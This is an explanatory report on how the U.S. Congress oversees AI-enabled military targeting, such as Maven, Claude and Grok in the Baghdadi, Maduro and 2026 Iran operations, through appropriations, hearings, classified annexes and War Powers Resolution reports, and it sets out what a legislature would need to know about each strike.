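# Oversight of Military AI Through Appropriations and War Powers Reporting

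## What would a legislature need to know about AI in a military operation?

Legislatures oversee their armed forces mainly by deciding how much money they get and for what, and by requiring the government to report what it does with them. In the United States, Congress holds both powers, and it developed its habits of oversight around things that members could count or visit, such as ships, troops and bases. Armed forces now also depend on software that picks objects out of drone footage, merges intelligence from many sources and suggests what to attack. American commanders have used it on a large scale, most recently in the 2026 air campaign against Iran. The information Congress would need to judge that use depends on which stage of an attack the software is used in.

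### How an attack comes about, and where AI enters

Targeting is the military term for choosing what to attack and with what. American forces follow a joint targeting cycle, which the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides into six phases. A commander sets objectives; staff officers develop and rank targets, then work out which weapons suit them; the commander approves a list and assigns forces; units carry out the attacks; and analysts assess the results. Targets that turn up too late for the day's plan go through a shorter sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), which soldiers call the kill chain and which may last only minutes. The phases overlap and repeat, and software can be used in nearly all of them.

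Finding means detecting something that might matter, such as a launcher or a truck. Sensors collect far more than people can watch. In 2022, an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI-enabled targeting and command software, built by Palantir, does the first sorting. Its computer-vision models (programs trained to recognize objects in images) scan live satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target on the user's screen. Mistakes can begin at this stage. In early tests, the system identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent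 in snowfall, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Its performance has improved a great deal since.

To identify a detected object as a target, staff must establish what it is and exactly where it is. Intelligence agencies vet the information behind it, and officers then validate the target, which includes checking that an attack would comply with the law of war. In Maven, analysts confirm or reject the labels that the software proposes. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun 2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes other software that works by inference, flagging a person as a potential target because data on his daily habits resemble data on other suspects. Nobody can check such a resemblance by eye, as an analyst can check a labeled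 tank.

Staff then rank validated targets by priority on a single list for the joint force commander, the officer who directs all the services in an operation. Software that proposes the order influences which candidates a busy staff looks at first and which it never gets to. A former technical chief of Maven told the author of a book on the program that its large language models can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time.

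The commander approves the target list in whole or in part. For a fleeting target, operations staff check the rules of engagement, the law of war and the list of places that forces may not strike, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval, all in a single step. AI can supply much of the information the approver reads. Maven ranks available aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel. In Iran, the Pentagon reportedly also used AI to evaluate whether attacks were legal, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York.

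Then someone orders the strike, which a Maven user can do from the same screen. Decision-support software can still be used at this step. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system, for example, reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. This is also the only step that can involve an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention.

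After a strike, analysts assess the damage against what the commander wanted and recommend whether to strike again. AI can help them read the imagery. If the same system both proposes a target and helps judge the result, a mistake about what a building was can carry over into the record of the strike.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system analyzes data and suggests targets, priorities or plans, but a person decides whether to use force. Blanchard and Bruun compare these systems with autonomous weapons using the example of a machine that mistakes a civilian for a fighter. An autonomous weapon may attack the civilian at once, whereas a decision-support system's mistake leads to harm only if someone believes it and acts on it.

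Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems therefore need different safeguards. For an autonomous weapon, designers and commanders can limit the kinds of target, the area and the duration in advance, and can keep a means of shutting it off. For decision support, safety depends on whether the user can question, correct or reject the output. People often trust a machine's output over their own judgment, a tendency psychologists call automation bias, and this becomes more dangerous when there are many recommendations and little time. Dorsey (2025) argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* that governments have underestimated decision-support systems because a human makes the final check. By her account, militaries in recent conflicts have used these systems to select and even nominate targets.

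The same system can also move between the two categories. The American Patriot missile battery has a manual mode, in which a person decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, and an automatic mode, in which the battery fires by itself. The hardware is the same in both, so a legislator learns more by asking how a unit was running the system that day than by asking what kind of system it owns. The special reviews in American policy apply to weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy does not cover systems that are not weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), so software that only makes recommendations falls outside it.

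### The four questions

"AI was used" is true of an operation in which a program sorted satellite photographs for an analyst who then studied each one. It is equally true of an operation in which a program proposed the building and a tired officer clicked through. Four questions separate such cases:

1. Was AI used?
2. At which step of the targeting cycle?
3. What did people do with its output?
4. Did it change what was struck or who was harmed?

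Whether a strike was legal depends heavily on what people did with the AI system's output. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. An officer who approves a recommended target after a glance, without checking it against other intelligence, has not verified it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that although what is feasible depends on circumstances, a force that chooses a method that leaves no time to check cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse.

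To assign blame, a legislature also needs to know at which step the error occurred. Commanders and states remain legally responsible however much software they use. But a wrongful strike might result from an old database, a bad model output, a careless operator or a commander who demanded an impossible pace. Each has a different remedy, and disciplining the operator would not correct the database.

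To make funding decisions, a legislature needs to know whether the software made a difference. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS treats this as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity. But it measures speed and labor, and a committee deciding on next year's budget would also want to know how often the targets were wrong. That is harder to find out because it means asking what planners would have done without the system. Even for the Iran campaign, whose tempo commanders linked to AI, Just Security concedes that nobody can say definitively that AI made the pace possible.

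A legislature deciding whether to change the law needs to know where in an operation AI matters most. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), published on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes AI as used mainly before the use of force, in planning, targeting and evaluation. If that is right, a statute that only requires a person to approve each strike would leave most of AI's influence unchanged.

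### The tools Congress has

Congress funds the military through two kinds of law. Authorization sets defense policy and approves programs, chiefly in the yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress can use it to order the Pentagon to write a rule, test a system or send a report. The NDAA does not give the Pentagon budget authority, the legal power to commit public funds (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The armed services committees usually attach a report to their versions of the bill with further directions to agencies, and members do not debate or amend that text on the floor.

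Through appropriations, Congress can raise or cut a program's funding, attach conditions, or forbid spending for a stated purpose. It also gets information, since the Pentagon has to justify each part of its yearly budget request in detailed exhibits. Those exhibits describe programs and prices, but Congress can't tell from the price of a software license whether users check the software's recommendations, because the license costs the same either way.

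Reporting requirements oblige the executive to report to Congress at fixed intervals or after certain events. For example, a president must submit a written report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, points out that such duties presume distinct, identifiable actions, whereas a command system may run in the background around the clock. Congress would have to decide which decisions or incidents during that continuous operation should trigger a report.

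Members question officials in hearings, most regularly when the services defend the budget request. On May 14, 2026, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer appeared before a House Armed Services subcommittee. In his *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) said that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in the Iran operation, that Maven had more than 50,000 users, and that the time needed to synchronize targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. The statement establishes that the forces used AI in the campaign as a whole, but it includes no error rate, no account of any single strike and no mention of civilian casualties.

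Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) can spend months reading files and interviewing officials, which few members of Congress have time to do. An inspector general audits and investigates a department from within and reports to both its head and Congress, while the GAO works for Congress directly. In April 2025 the GAO found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its effort to connect sensors and commanders across the services, an effort in which Maven now plays a central part. The GAO reached this finding about management by asking for plans and goals that turned out not to exist.

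### Who may read the secret parts

Much of what would answer the four questions is secret. Congress receives secret information through classified annexes, the parts of a bill's report or an official report that only authorized readers may open. Members of Congress have access because of their office and need no security clearance, though House members take a secrecy oath. Their staff need clearances and must sign nondisclosure agreements. Each committee's rules determine who sees the information it holds and on what conditions (Congressional Research Service 2011), and special small groups receive the most sensitive information. In practice, the readers are members of the relevant committees and a few of their aides. Members of other committees may vote on the bill without having read the annex, which voters never see.

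Annexes also differ in legal force. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for fiscal year 2026 says the intelligence committees use an annex because secrecy prevents them from publishing many of their decisions on funding and policy. The schedule of authorized amounts in such an annex is law, but the committees' opinions and directions are not. The government's lawyers pressed this point, and the Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI* accepted it as a correction. A committee could therefore write a strict instruction about AI targeting into an annex, but the instruction would not be legally binding, and the Pentagon would follow it only as far as it wanted to stay on good terms with the people who fund it.

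### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has given the best-known account of why this oversight may fail. Her Just Security article *The Double Black Box*, which previews her 2025 book of the same name, describes national security decisions as one black box, because they are classified and outside checks on them are weak. AI systems are another, because users and even programmers generally cannot tell why a system reached its recommendation. When officials use AI to make national security decisions, Congress, courts, inspectors general and the government's own lawyers have a harder time overseeing those decisions, and the officials themselves do not fully understand them. *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the book published by the Miller Center, further argues that power moves from lawyers to engineers, who build priorities into a system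 before any lawyer sees an operation, and that it may be impossible to trace a contractor's training data.

Secrecy is nearly the only obstacle to learning whether AI was used in an operation and at which step. Nobody has to interpret a neural network to learn which software a targeting staff used. The government knows this or could find out from its own records, and it chooses what to disclose. Agencies have more room to disclose than they suggest. When Congress required declassification review of important opinions of the secret court that oversees foreign surveillance, the public learned how certain programs worked and whether agencies had obeyed the rules. Patel reasonably infers that more could come out about AI too. Records can also show most of what people did with an AI system's output, provided that someone kept them. Human Rights Watch lists missing documentation and lack of time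 as forms of opacity, alongside classification and trade secrets, and orders and funding can address those first two.

The technical part of the problem is narrower and arises when an investigator asks why a system picked a particular building. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one expert observes that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check each other, whereas understanding how an AI reached its decision is almost impossible. Overseers can partly get around this by measuring how often a system errs, as the early tank tests did, without knowing why it errs. But test results often don't hold in new terrain and new wars, and an average error rate reveals little about one strike. The difficulty becomes a legal one if the planner's only reason for believing that a target was military was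 the software's score, because then there is no justification to declassify.

Much of the problem predates AI. The book's examples include the Gulf of Tonkin affair of 1964, when the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers and Congress granted an open-ended authority for war, drone strikes that outsiders could not attribute to either the CIA or the Pentagon, and an intelligence office that misunderstood surveillance tools and misdescribed them to a court. The thin staffing and limited expertise that Deeks finds in Congress do not depend on AI either, and neither does the political incentive to avoid scrutiny. Patel doubts that members and their staff could evaluate detailed information about AI systems if they had it, and repeats Deeks's warning that many in both parties regard AI as the key to competing with China and may not want to ask.

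## How did AI's role in recent operations become known?

The Pentagon could disclose after any operation which software its targeting staffs used, but so far the public has mostly found out in other ways. A journalist's book, newspaper reports, officials' remarks and a lawsuit over air pollution revealed AI's role in three American operations: the 2019 raid on the leader of the Islamic State, the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, and the air campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. None of the public facts about AI in these operations came from a legally required report.

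### The Baghdadi and Maduro raids

In October 2019, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, died when American special forces raided the compound in Syria where he was hiding. The public did not learn that the military had used Maven in the operation until March 2026, when Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson published *Project Maven*, a history of the program. Just Security points out that, by her account, AI has been part of American targeting since at least 2019. The book draws on extensive research and interviews and deals mainly with 2016 to 2021, according to a review by Cullen (2026) in *Rules of engagement*.

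Cullen writes that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the project in those years, set two conditions for using AI in war: people would still make the final targeting decisions, and the laws of war would apply to AI as to any other method. Knowing that the military used Maven against Baghdadi is not enough to judge whether the raid met those conditions, because Maven might have helped find the compound or might only have put drone video on a commander's screen. Congress passed several defense budgets before the book came out. Some members may have known about Maven's part in the raid, but if they learned it in a classified setting, they could not have raised it in a public debate about the program.

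American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in a raid in January 2026. Weeks later, in February, the Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Just Security and the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) both summarize that reporting, but neither describes a particular task that Claude performed. Their descriptions would fit an analyst having Claude summarize Venezuelan documents weeks in advance or a planner asking it to compare routes into the compound.

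### What the Anthropic dispute exposed

The Maduro raid also helped set off a dispute that made the terms of military AI contracts public. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it has never publicly outlined the full range of uses it has for their models. Anthropic's usage policy forbids using its models to incite violence or develop weapons. According to press reports summarized by the Service, the company asked how the Pentagon was using Claude, and officials began to worry that it might object to some uses and try to limit them. The Pentagon then asked Anthropic and the other companies to allow use of their models for "all lawful purposes."

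Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its policy but refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the best current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to bar defense contractors from working with it, while allowing up to six months to phase out its products. Hegseth quickly signed a deal with OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use" of its products, a new government requirement, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

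Anthropic sued on March 9, and on March 26 a federal district court in California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against the government's measures. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington denied the company's request for a stay. The Congressional Research Service interprets that denial as undoing the injunction.

Until Anthropic's dispute with the government became public, few people outside the negotiations could have known that a private company's usage policy was one of the limits on how the military used a leading AI model. Anthropic could change that policy on its own, and Congress had no part in writing it. The government's preferred term, "lawful use," replaces the company's limits with those set by law. But Congress has not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be, so the term adds no AI-specific limits to the law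 of war and other rules that already applied.

While defending its record in the dispute, Anthropic also said that the Pentagon and other national security agencies used its models for intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Intelligence analysis and planning come early in the targeting cycle, well before anyone orders a strike.

The argument was largely about autonomous weapons, although the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model in one. The reported uses in Venezuela and Iran were of a different kind. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the spread of modern AI into many more kinds of military work is a more urgent problem than autonomy itself. The record of these operations supports that view.

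### The campaign against Iran

The bombing of Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, began the day after Trump's order. The Wall Street Journal soon reported that the military had used Claude, connected to Maven, to help plan thousands of strikes despite the ban, as NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* recounts. NBC News and the Washington Post also described Maven's role. The Post reported that Maven used classified satellite and surveillance data to propose and rank targets, according to Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*. Senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. This is the clearest public account of where in the targeting cycle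 the forces used AI, which was in developing and ranking targets and matching weapons to them.

In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the region, publicly confirmed that his troops were using "a variety of advanced AI tools." His statement mattered because it put on the record what the public had known from press reports. But he did not specify which tools they were using or which decisions the tools informed.

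Most of the other public facts about the campaign are counts. American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Just Security describes this as ten times what they could process before Maven. Each target may have received more than 86 seconds of attention, since many people work in parallel and planners prepare the opening strikes of a war long in advance. The government has not published how many people validated targets or when each target entered the list, and both would be needed to know how much checking took place.

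According to the White House's April 8 count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. In his May 14 testimony, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave the same total for strikes enabled by Maven and its companion data platform. Because he credited the software with the whole campaign, his figure doesn't distinguish strikes in which Maven proposed the target from those in which it only displayed a target that analysts had chosen years before. Stanley also wrote that the software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but did not say which part of the process now takes seconds.

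When the chairman, Don Bacon, asked each witness for an achievement that had directly affected combat, Stanley chose Maven. He said that every combatant command (the large joint headquarters that run American operations) now uses it and that nearly every unit engaged in operations anywhere has used it, according to the transcript in Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*. If that is right, almost every American operation now involves AI, and a legislator learns little by asking only whether it was used.

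### The xAI declaration

The most specific official statement about AI's role in the Iran campaign came from a lawsuit over gas turbines. xAI runs dozens of them in Southaven, Mississippi, to power the data centers behind its chatbot, Grok. In April 2026 the civil rights group NAACP sued the company under the Clean Air Act, arguing that the turbines needed permits and pollution controls, and asked the court to shut them down. On June 15 the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side and asked the court to dismiss the case (Mississippi Free Press, *Trump Administration Backs xAI in Southaven Air Pollution Lawsuit*, 2026). To show that national security was at stake, the department attached a sworn statement by Stanley.

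Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that Stanley said the military had used Grok in recent attacks on Iran. He swore that Grok was already in use within Maven and that Maven had made it possible to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours, according to an AFP report carried in Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. He also praised the "greatly increased operational efficiency" from the government version of Grok. The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines* quotes him as saying that Grok was one of only four AI models supporting critical operations on the military's Secret and Top Secret networks.

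Some headlines went further, such as eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*. But in the sentence that AFP quoted, Stanley credited Maven with the 2,000 targets and praised Grok separately. Just Security reads the two together, describing Grok as having contributed to the Maven workflows behind those strikes. The published quotations don't settle whether it did, because they don't show which 96 hours he meant or when Grok joined the system. According to press reports, Claude was working inside Maven when the bombing began, so either model, or both, could have been running during that period. The quotations also don't specify what Grok did, and supporting the strikes could mean summarizing intelligence reports or proposing targets.

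A sworn statement deserves more trust than a press briefing because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. But the government was trying to persuade a judge that turning off a power supply would hurt the military, so Stanley had a strong incentive to stress how much Grok did and no incentive to mention its mistakes. The NAACP, whose case concerned air quality, had little reason to challenge his statements about targeting.

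His written statement to the House subcommittee a month earlier had not named Grok, Claude or any other model used in the Iran strikes. At that hearing, Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pressed another witness, Under Secretary Emil Michael, about xAI stock that Michael had held in office and sold for about five times its earlier value. Michael replied that he had recused himself from all matters concerning the company until he sold. Khanna's questions were about a conflict of interest and did not bring out how the military was using the company's model in the war.

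The table sets out what became known about each operation and how.

| Fact | Date of operation | Date it became known | Channel | Which of the four questions it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The military used Maven in the Baghdadi raid | October 2019 | March 2026 | Katrina Manson's book | Was AI used? |
| The military used Claude in the Maduro raid | January 2026 | February 2026 | Wall Street Journal report | Was AI used? |
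| Maven identified priority targets and helped choose weapons in Iran | From February 28, 2026 | March 2026 | Press reports and officials' remarks | Was AI used? At which step, in general terms |
| Troops in the Iran campaign used "advanced AI tools" | From February 28, 2026 | March 2026 | Admiral Cooper's public confirmation | Was AI used? |
| Forces selected more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | First day of the Iran campaign | March 2026 | Press reports | None; it measures pace |
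| Maven "enabled" strikes on more than 13,000 targets in 38 days | February 28 to early April 2026 | Total on April 8, link to Maven on May 14, 2026 | White House count, then testimony to a House subcommittee | Was AI used? For the campaign as a whole |
| Grok worked within Maven, which "enabled" strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours | During the Iran campaign, exact days not public | June 15, 2026 | Sworn declaration in the xAI pollution lawsuit | Was AI used? |

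None of these facts shows what people did with the AI's output in a particular case or whether any target would have been different without it.

### What members of Congress asked

On March 12, 2026, after a strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth to ask what role AI had played in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations (Jacobs, Ansari and Crow, 2026). If AI had played a role, they wanted to know whether and when a person had reviewed the results. They also asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. These questions cover most of what a legislature would need to know about one strike. The members asked for written answers by March 20.

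Members of Congress sent other letters that week. Forty-six Democratic senators demanded a swift investigation of the school strike, according to The National's *US Democrats demand answers to Iran primary school bombing* (2026). Their letter, released by the Office of Sen. Peters (2026), set Hegseth a deadline of March 18. The Office of Rep. Scholten published her request for a full briefing, including on any role of "automated or AI-enabled targeting systems." No reply to the questions about AI appears to be public. Officials do not have to answer such letters, even those with more than a hundred signatures. Committees can issue subpoenas, but the majority party controls that power, and Republicans held both chambers.

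The House Armed Services Committee was best placed to demand details, but its Republican chairman, Mike Rogers, showed little interest in them. In early March he told NOTUS that Congress lacked a detailed enough view to know whether a person always approved strikes. "My plate is full already," he said, adding that he was not looking for that kind of detail. Rob Wittman, another Republican on the committee, was confident that a person always decides whether to use a weapon. He may be right, but Rogers's remark suggests that the committee could not verify this. Adam Smith, the committee's top Democrat, said Congress needed a lot more information and promised to press for classified briefings. In the Senate, Mark Kelly told defense officials at a hearing that Congress had set no clear legal framework for AI in lethal operations, while the companies had at least published safety frameworks of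 their own.

Stanley's hearing on May 14 was the best public chance to ask. Members spent much of it on startup hubs, drones, university research and biotechnology. The sharpest question about targeting came near the end, with votes pending on the House floor, from Sara Jacobs, a guest of the subcommittee. She pointed out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy covers weapons, while Maven works earlier, finding and classifying potential targets. She asked which policy ensured human responsibility at that stage. Stanley began his answer by citing various policies on lethal force that long predate AI. Those policies still bind people who use AI, but rules written for staffs that assembled targets by hand would not tell an officer how to check a recommendation that arrives with hundreds of others.

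Stanley's written statement touched on the March letter's question about legal determinations. He wrote that some AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) on the Pentagon's general AI platform gave real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, and he presented them as replacements for static manuals. He did not connect them to the Iran campaign, so it remained unclear whether AI helped judge the legality of actual strikes.

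On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing solely on military AI. The commission is a body of House members led jointly by the Democrat James McGovern and the Republican Chris Smith, and it neither writes the defense bills nor controls defense money. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university, and none from the Pentagon. The seven documents submitted for the record were press articles, research, advocacy statements, and United Nations and Red Cross papers. Members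 can learn about the risks of AI targeting from a hearing like this, but these witnesses had no access to the records of American operations.

### What Congress may know in secret

Of the channels in the table, the May 14 hearing comes closest to a formal duty to inform Congress. But the committee invited the witness, he chose what to put in his statement, and no law required him to report on AI in strikes.

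Congress may know more than the public does. The secretaries of defense and state, the CIA director and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff were due to brief members on the Iran operations, according to a letter released by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Such briefings, or the classified annexes of reports, may have covered AI. People without access to them have to rely on what members say afterward, which is an imperfect guide.

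Early signs suggest that the leaders had not learned much. Rogers and Smith, who head their parties on the committee that oversees the military, both told NOTUS that they lacked a clear picture. Smith also signed the March 12 letter asking whether AI was used at all, as did Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who receives some of the most sensitive briefings in government. They would have had less reason to ask if officials had already told them, though members sometimes ask in public about things they know privately to get an answer they can repeat. This evidence covers only the period up to mid-March. Smith may have received the classified briefings he wanted, but if so, their content has stayed secret.

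The matter was still unresolved for everyone else eight months after the bombing began. On November 2, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what members should ask Pentagon officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

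## What must a president report to Congress about the use of force, and does it cover AI?

The members who wrote to Hegseth about the Iran strikes could not make him answer, but a president who sends forces into a new conflict must report to Congress even if no one asks. The War Powers Resolution imposes this duty. Congress passed it over President Richard Nixon's veto in November 1973, as American involvement in Vietnam was ending. Its drafters wanted Congress to share in decisions to enter a war and to stay in it, so they required the report to explain why the president used force and on what authority, but not how the armed forces would choose their targets.

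### What the Resolution requires

The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. Unless Congress has declared war, section 4(a), as it appears in the U.S. Code, also requires a written report within 48 hours when American forces enter:

- hostilities, or a situation that clearly points to imminent involvement in them;
- another country's land, airspace or waters with combat equipment, unless the deployment is only for supply, replacement, repair or training;
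- a foreign nation where combat-equipped American forces are already present, in numbers that substantially enlarge them.

In each case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution*, the president must report the circumstances that made it necessary to send forces, the constitutional and legislative authority for sending them, and the estimated scope and duration of the involvement. The law does not require the president to describe targets, weapons, casualties or how the forces planned their attacks. While the involvement lasts, the president must update Congress on its status, scope and duration at least every six months.

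Hostilities that require a report also trigger a 60-day limit under section 5(b). The president must stop using the forces within that time unless Congress declares war, authorizes the operation, extends the deadline or cannot meet because of an attack on the country. The president can take up to 30 more days to withdraw the troops by certifying in writing that their safety requires it. The 60 days run from the date the report was submitted or due, whichever is earlier, so a president gains no time by reporting late.

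Presidents usually write that a report is "consistent with" the War Powers Resolution without citing a paragraph, which leaves unclear which kind of report it is. They have had a reason to be vague. Lawfare explains that administrations have sometimes argued later that such a report concerned a deployment, not hostilities, so the 60-day clock never started.

The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate receive the report and refer it to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Foreign Relations committees, which deal with questions of war and peace. The armed services and appropriations committees, which authorize and fund Maven, have no assigned role in reviewing the report.

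### The 2026 report on Iran

Trump reported the bombing of Iran to Congress on March 2, 2026, two days after it began. In a letter of fewer than 500 words (White House, 2026), he described the threat from Iran and listed the kinds of sites that American forces had struck. He cited his constitutional powers as commander in chief and chief executive, but no statute authorizing the war. He wrote that it was "not possible at this time to know" the war's scope and duration. The table shows whether the letter answers each of the four questions.

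| Question | What the March 2 letter contains |
|---|---|
| Was AI used? | Nothing. Trump mentioned no software and called the attacks "precision strikes". |
| At which step of the targeting cycle? | Nothing. |
| What did people do with its output? | Nothing about review or approval. He wrote only that the forces planned and carried out the mission in a way meant to minimize civilian casualties. |
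| Did it change what was struck or who was harmed? | Four examples of the kinds of target, with no number of targets and no casualties. |

The sentence about civilian casualties comes closest to covering AI, but it describes an intention. Trump could have written it whether analysts spent hours on each building or approved a list at a glance.

The short deadline explains only some of these gaps. After two days nobody could have given a reliable count of the dead, and Trump could not have known whether AI had led to a mistake. But the Pentagon had installed Maven long before the war and knew which staffs used it, so he could have said whether AI was used and, at least in general terms, at what step. He left both out lawfully. The letter is more open to criticism for omitting the estimate of scope and duration that the Resolution requires.

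Congress could tell how many sites American forces had hit from Trump's report on an earlier attack on Iran, but not from his March 2026 letter. The forces bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on June 21, 2025, and Trump reported the strikes two days later. According to Manes (2025), he described them as "limited in scope and purpose" and again relied on his constitutional authority. The two letters hardly differ on method, and Trump gave much the same assurance in both about planning to minimize casualties. If the forces chose their targets in a new way in 2026, Congress could not tell from the letters.

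Trump used standard wording again when fighting resumed in July. He called the new strikes "defensive" and "limited", Roll Call reported, and repeated almost word for word the March sentence about forces remaining ready to take further action. White House lawyers have good reason to reuse language that has caused no legal trouble, so members cannot learn much by comparing the letters, even when the operations are very different.

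Congress may also receive information in classified form. A May 1 letter from the White House (2026) had a classified attachment, which Trump described as being about changes in the position of American forces in the region. Nothing in the public part of the letter suggests that the attachment covered how those forces picked targets.

### Asking for more under section 4(b)

Congress already has the power to request the missing information. Under section 4(b), the president "shall provide such other information as the Congress may request" to carry out its constitutional responsibilities on going to war and on the use of American forces abroad. The word "shall" makes this a duty, and in any ordinary reading, the use of forces abroad includes how they select targets. Congress could ask the president all four questions about a campaign or a single strike.

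Congress has made little use of the provision, partly because it sets no deadline or penalty and does not specify who may make a request on behalf of "the Congress". The House Democrats who signed the March letter about AI were a minority of one chamber, so the president could reasonably reply that Congress had requested nothing. A committee request would carry more weight. The clearest request would be a concurrent resolution, which passes both chambers by simple majority and does not go to the president for signature.

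An administration might object that a concurrent resolution cannot create a legal obligation, citing the Supreme Court's reasoning in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Congress could reply that the obligation already exists in a law that went through the full legislative process, and that the resolution only specifies what to provide. This argument is untested. An administration could also claim executive privilege, the president's asserted right to withhold certain internal information, and courts have been reluctant to settle such disputes about wars. Still, refusing a formal request from both chambers would do a president more political harm than ignoring a letter from the minority party.

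Congress has obtained details about particular operations before by listing them in law. Several examples appear in the notes in the U.S. Code. When Congress authorized 18 months of participation in the Lebanon peacekeeping force in 1983, it required reports at least every three months, covering five specified subjects in detail. For Haiti in 1994, it gave the president seven days to describe the mission and the general rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may use force, and 48 hours to report any change to them. It also required monthly reports that included armed incidents involving American forces.

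The Haiti law is the better precedent for AI because it covered the instructions troops were following, and a rule on how staff must check a software recommendation is the same kind of instruction. Congress asked for general rules, which don't expose individual operations, and it set a deadline for reporting changes. Such a law needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. It is easiest to pass when the president wants something from Congress, such as authorization to keep fighting.

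Members would also need to know what to ask. Just Security's *U.S. Boat Strike Campaign* lists 150 questions about American attacks on suspected drug boats, which began in September 2025. None is about software, but many are as precise as a useful request about AI would need to be. They cover how many forms of identification the military required before firing, how certain it had to be, who could approve a strike and whether that person had delegated the power. They also cover where staff logged their damage assessments and whether the military kept data and video for every launch. Congress later withheld money to obtain the footage.

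A request about AI could follow the same pattern. It could cover which system first proposed a target, what confidence the system reported, what other intelligence an analyst consulted and how long the check took. It could also cover how many of the system's recommendations the staff rejected during a campaign. A rejection rate near zero would help a committee decide where to look next, though it would not prove carelessness, since the recommendations might have been good. The military can provide this information only if it recorded it at the time.

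### Do strikes that put no Americans at risk count as hostilities?

The 60-day limit depends on the word "hostilities", which the Resolution does not define. The House Foreign Affairs Committee explained the choice in its 1973 report, quoted in a letter published by Senator Kaine's office (2026). The drafters had first written "armed conflict" and replaced it with "hostilities" because they considered it somewhat broader. They meant it to include a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired but there was a "clear and present danger of armed conflict". Later administrations have read it more narrowly, and two of their arguments matter for weapons that keep American personnel out of danger.

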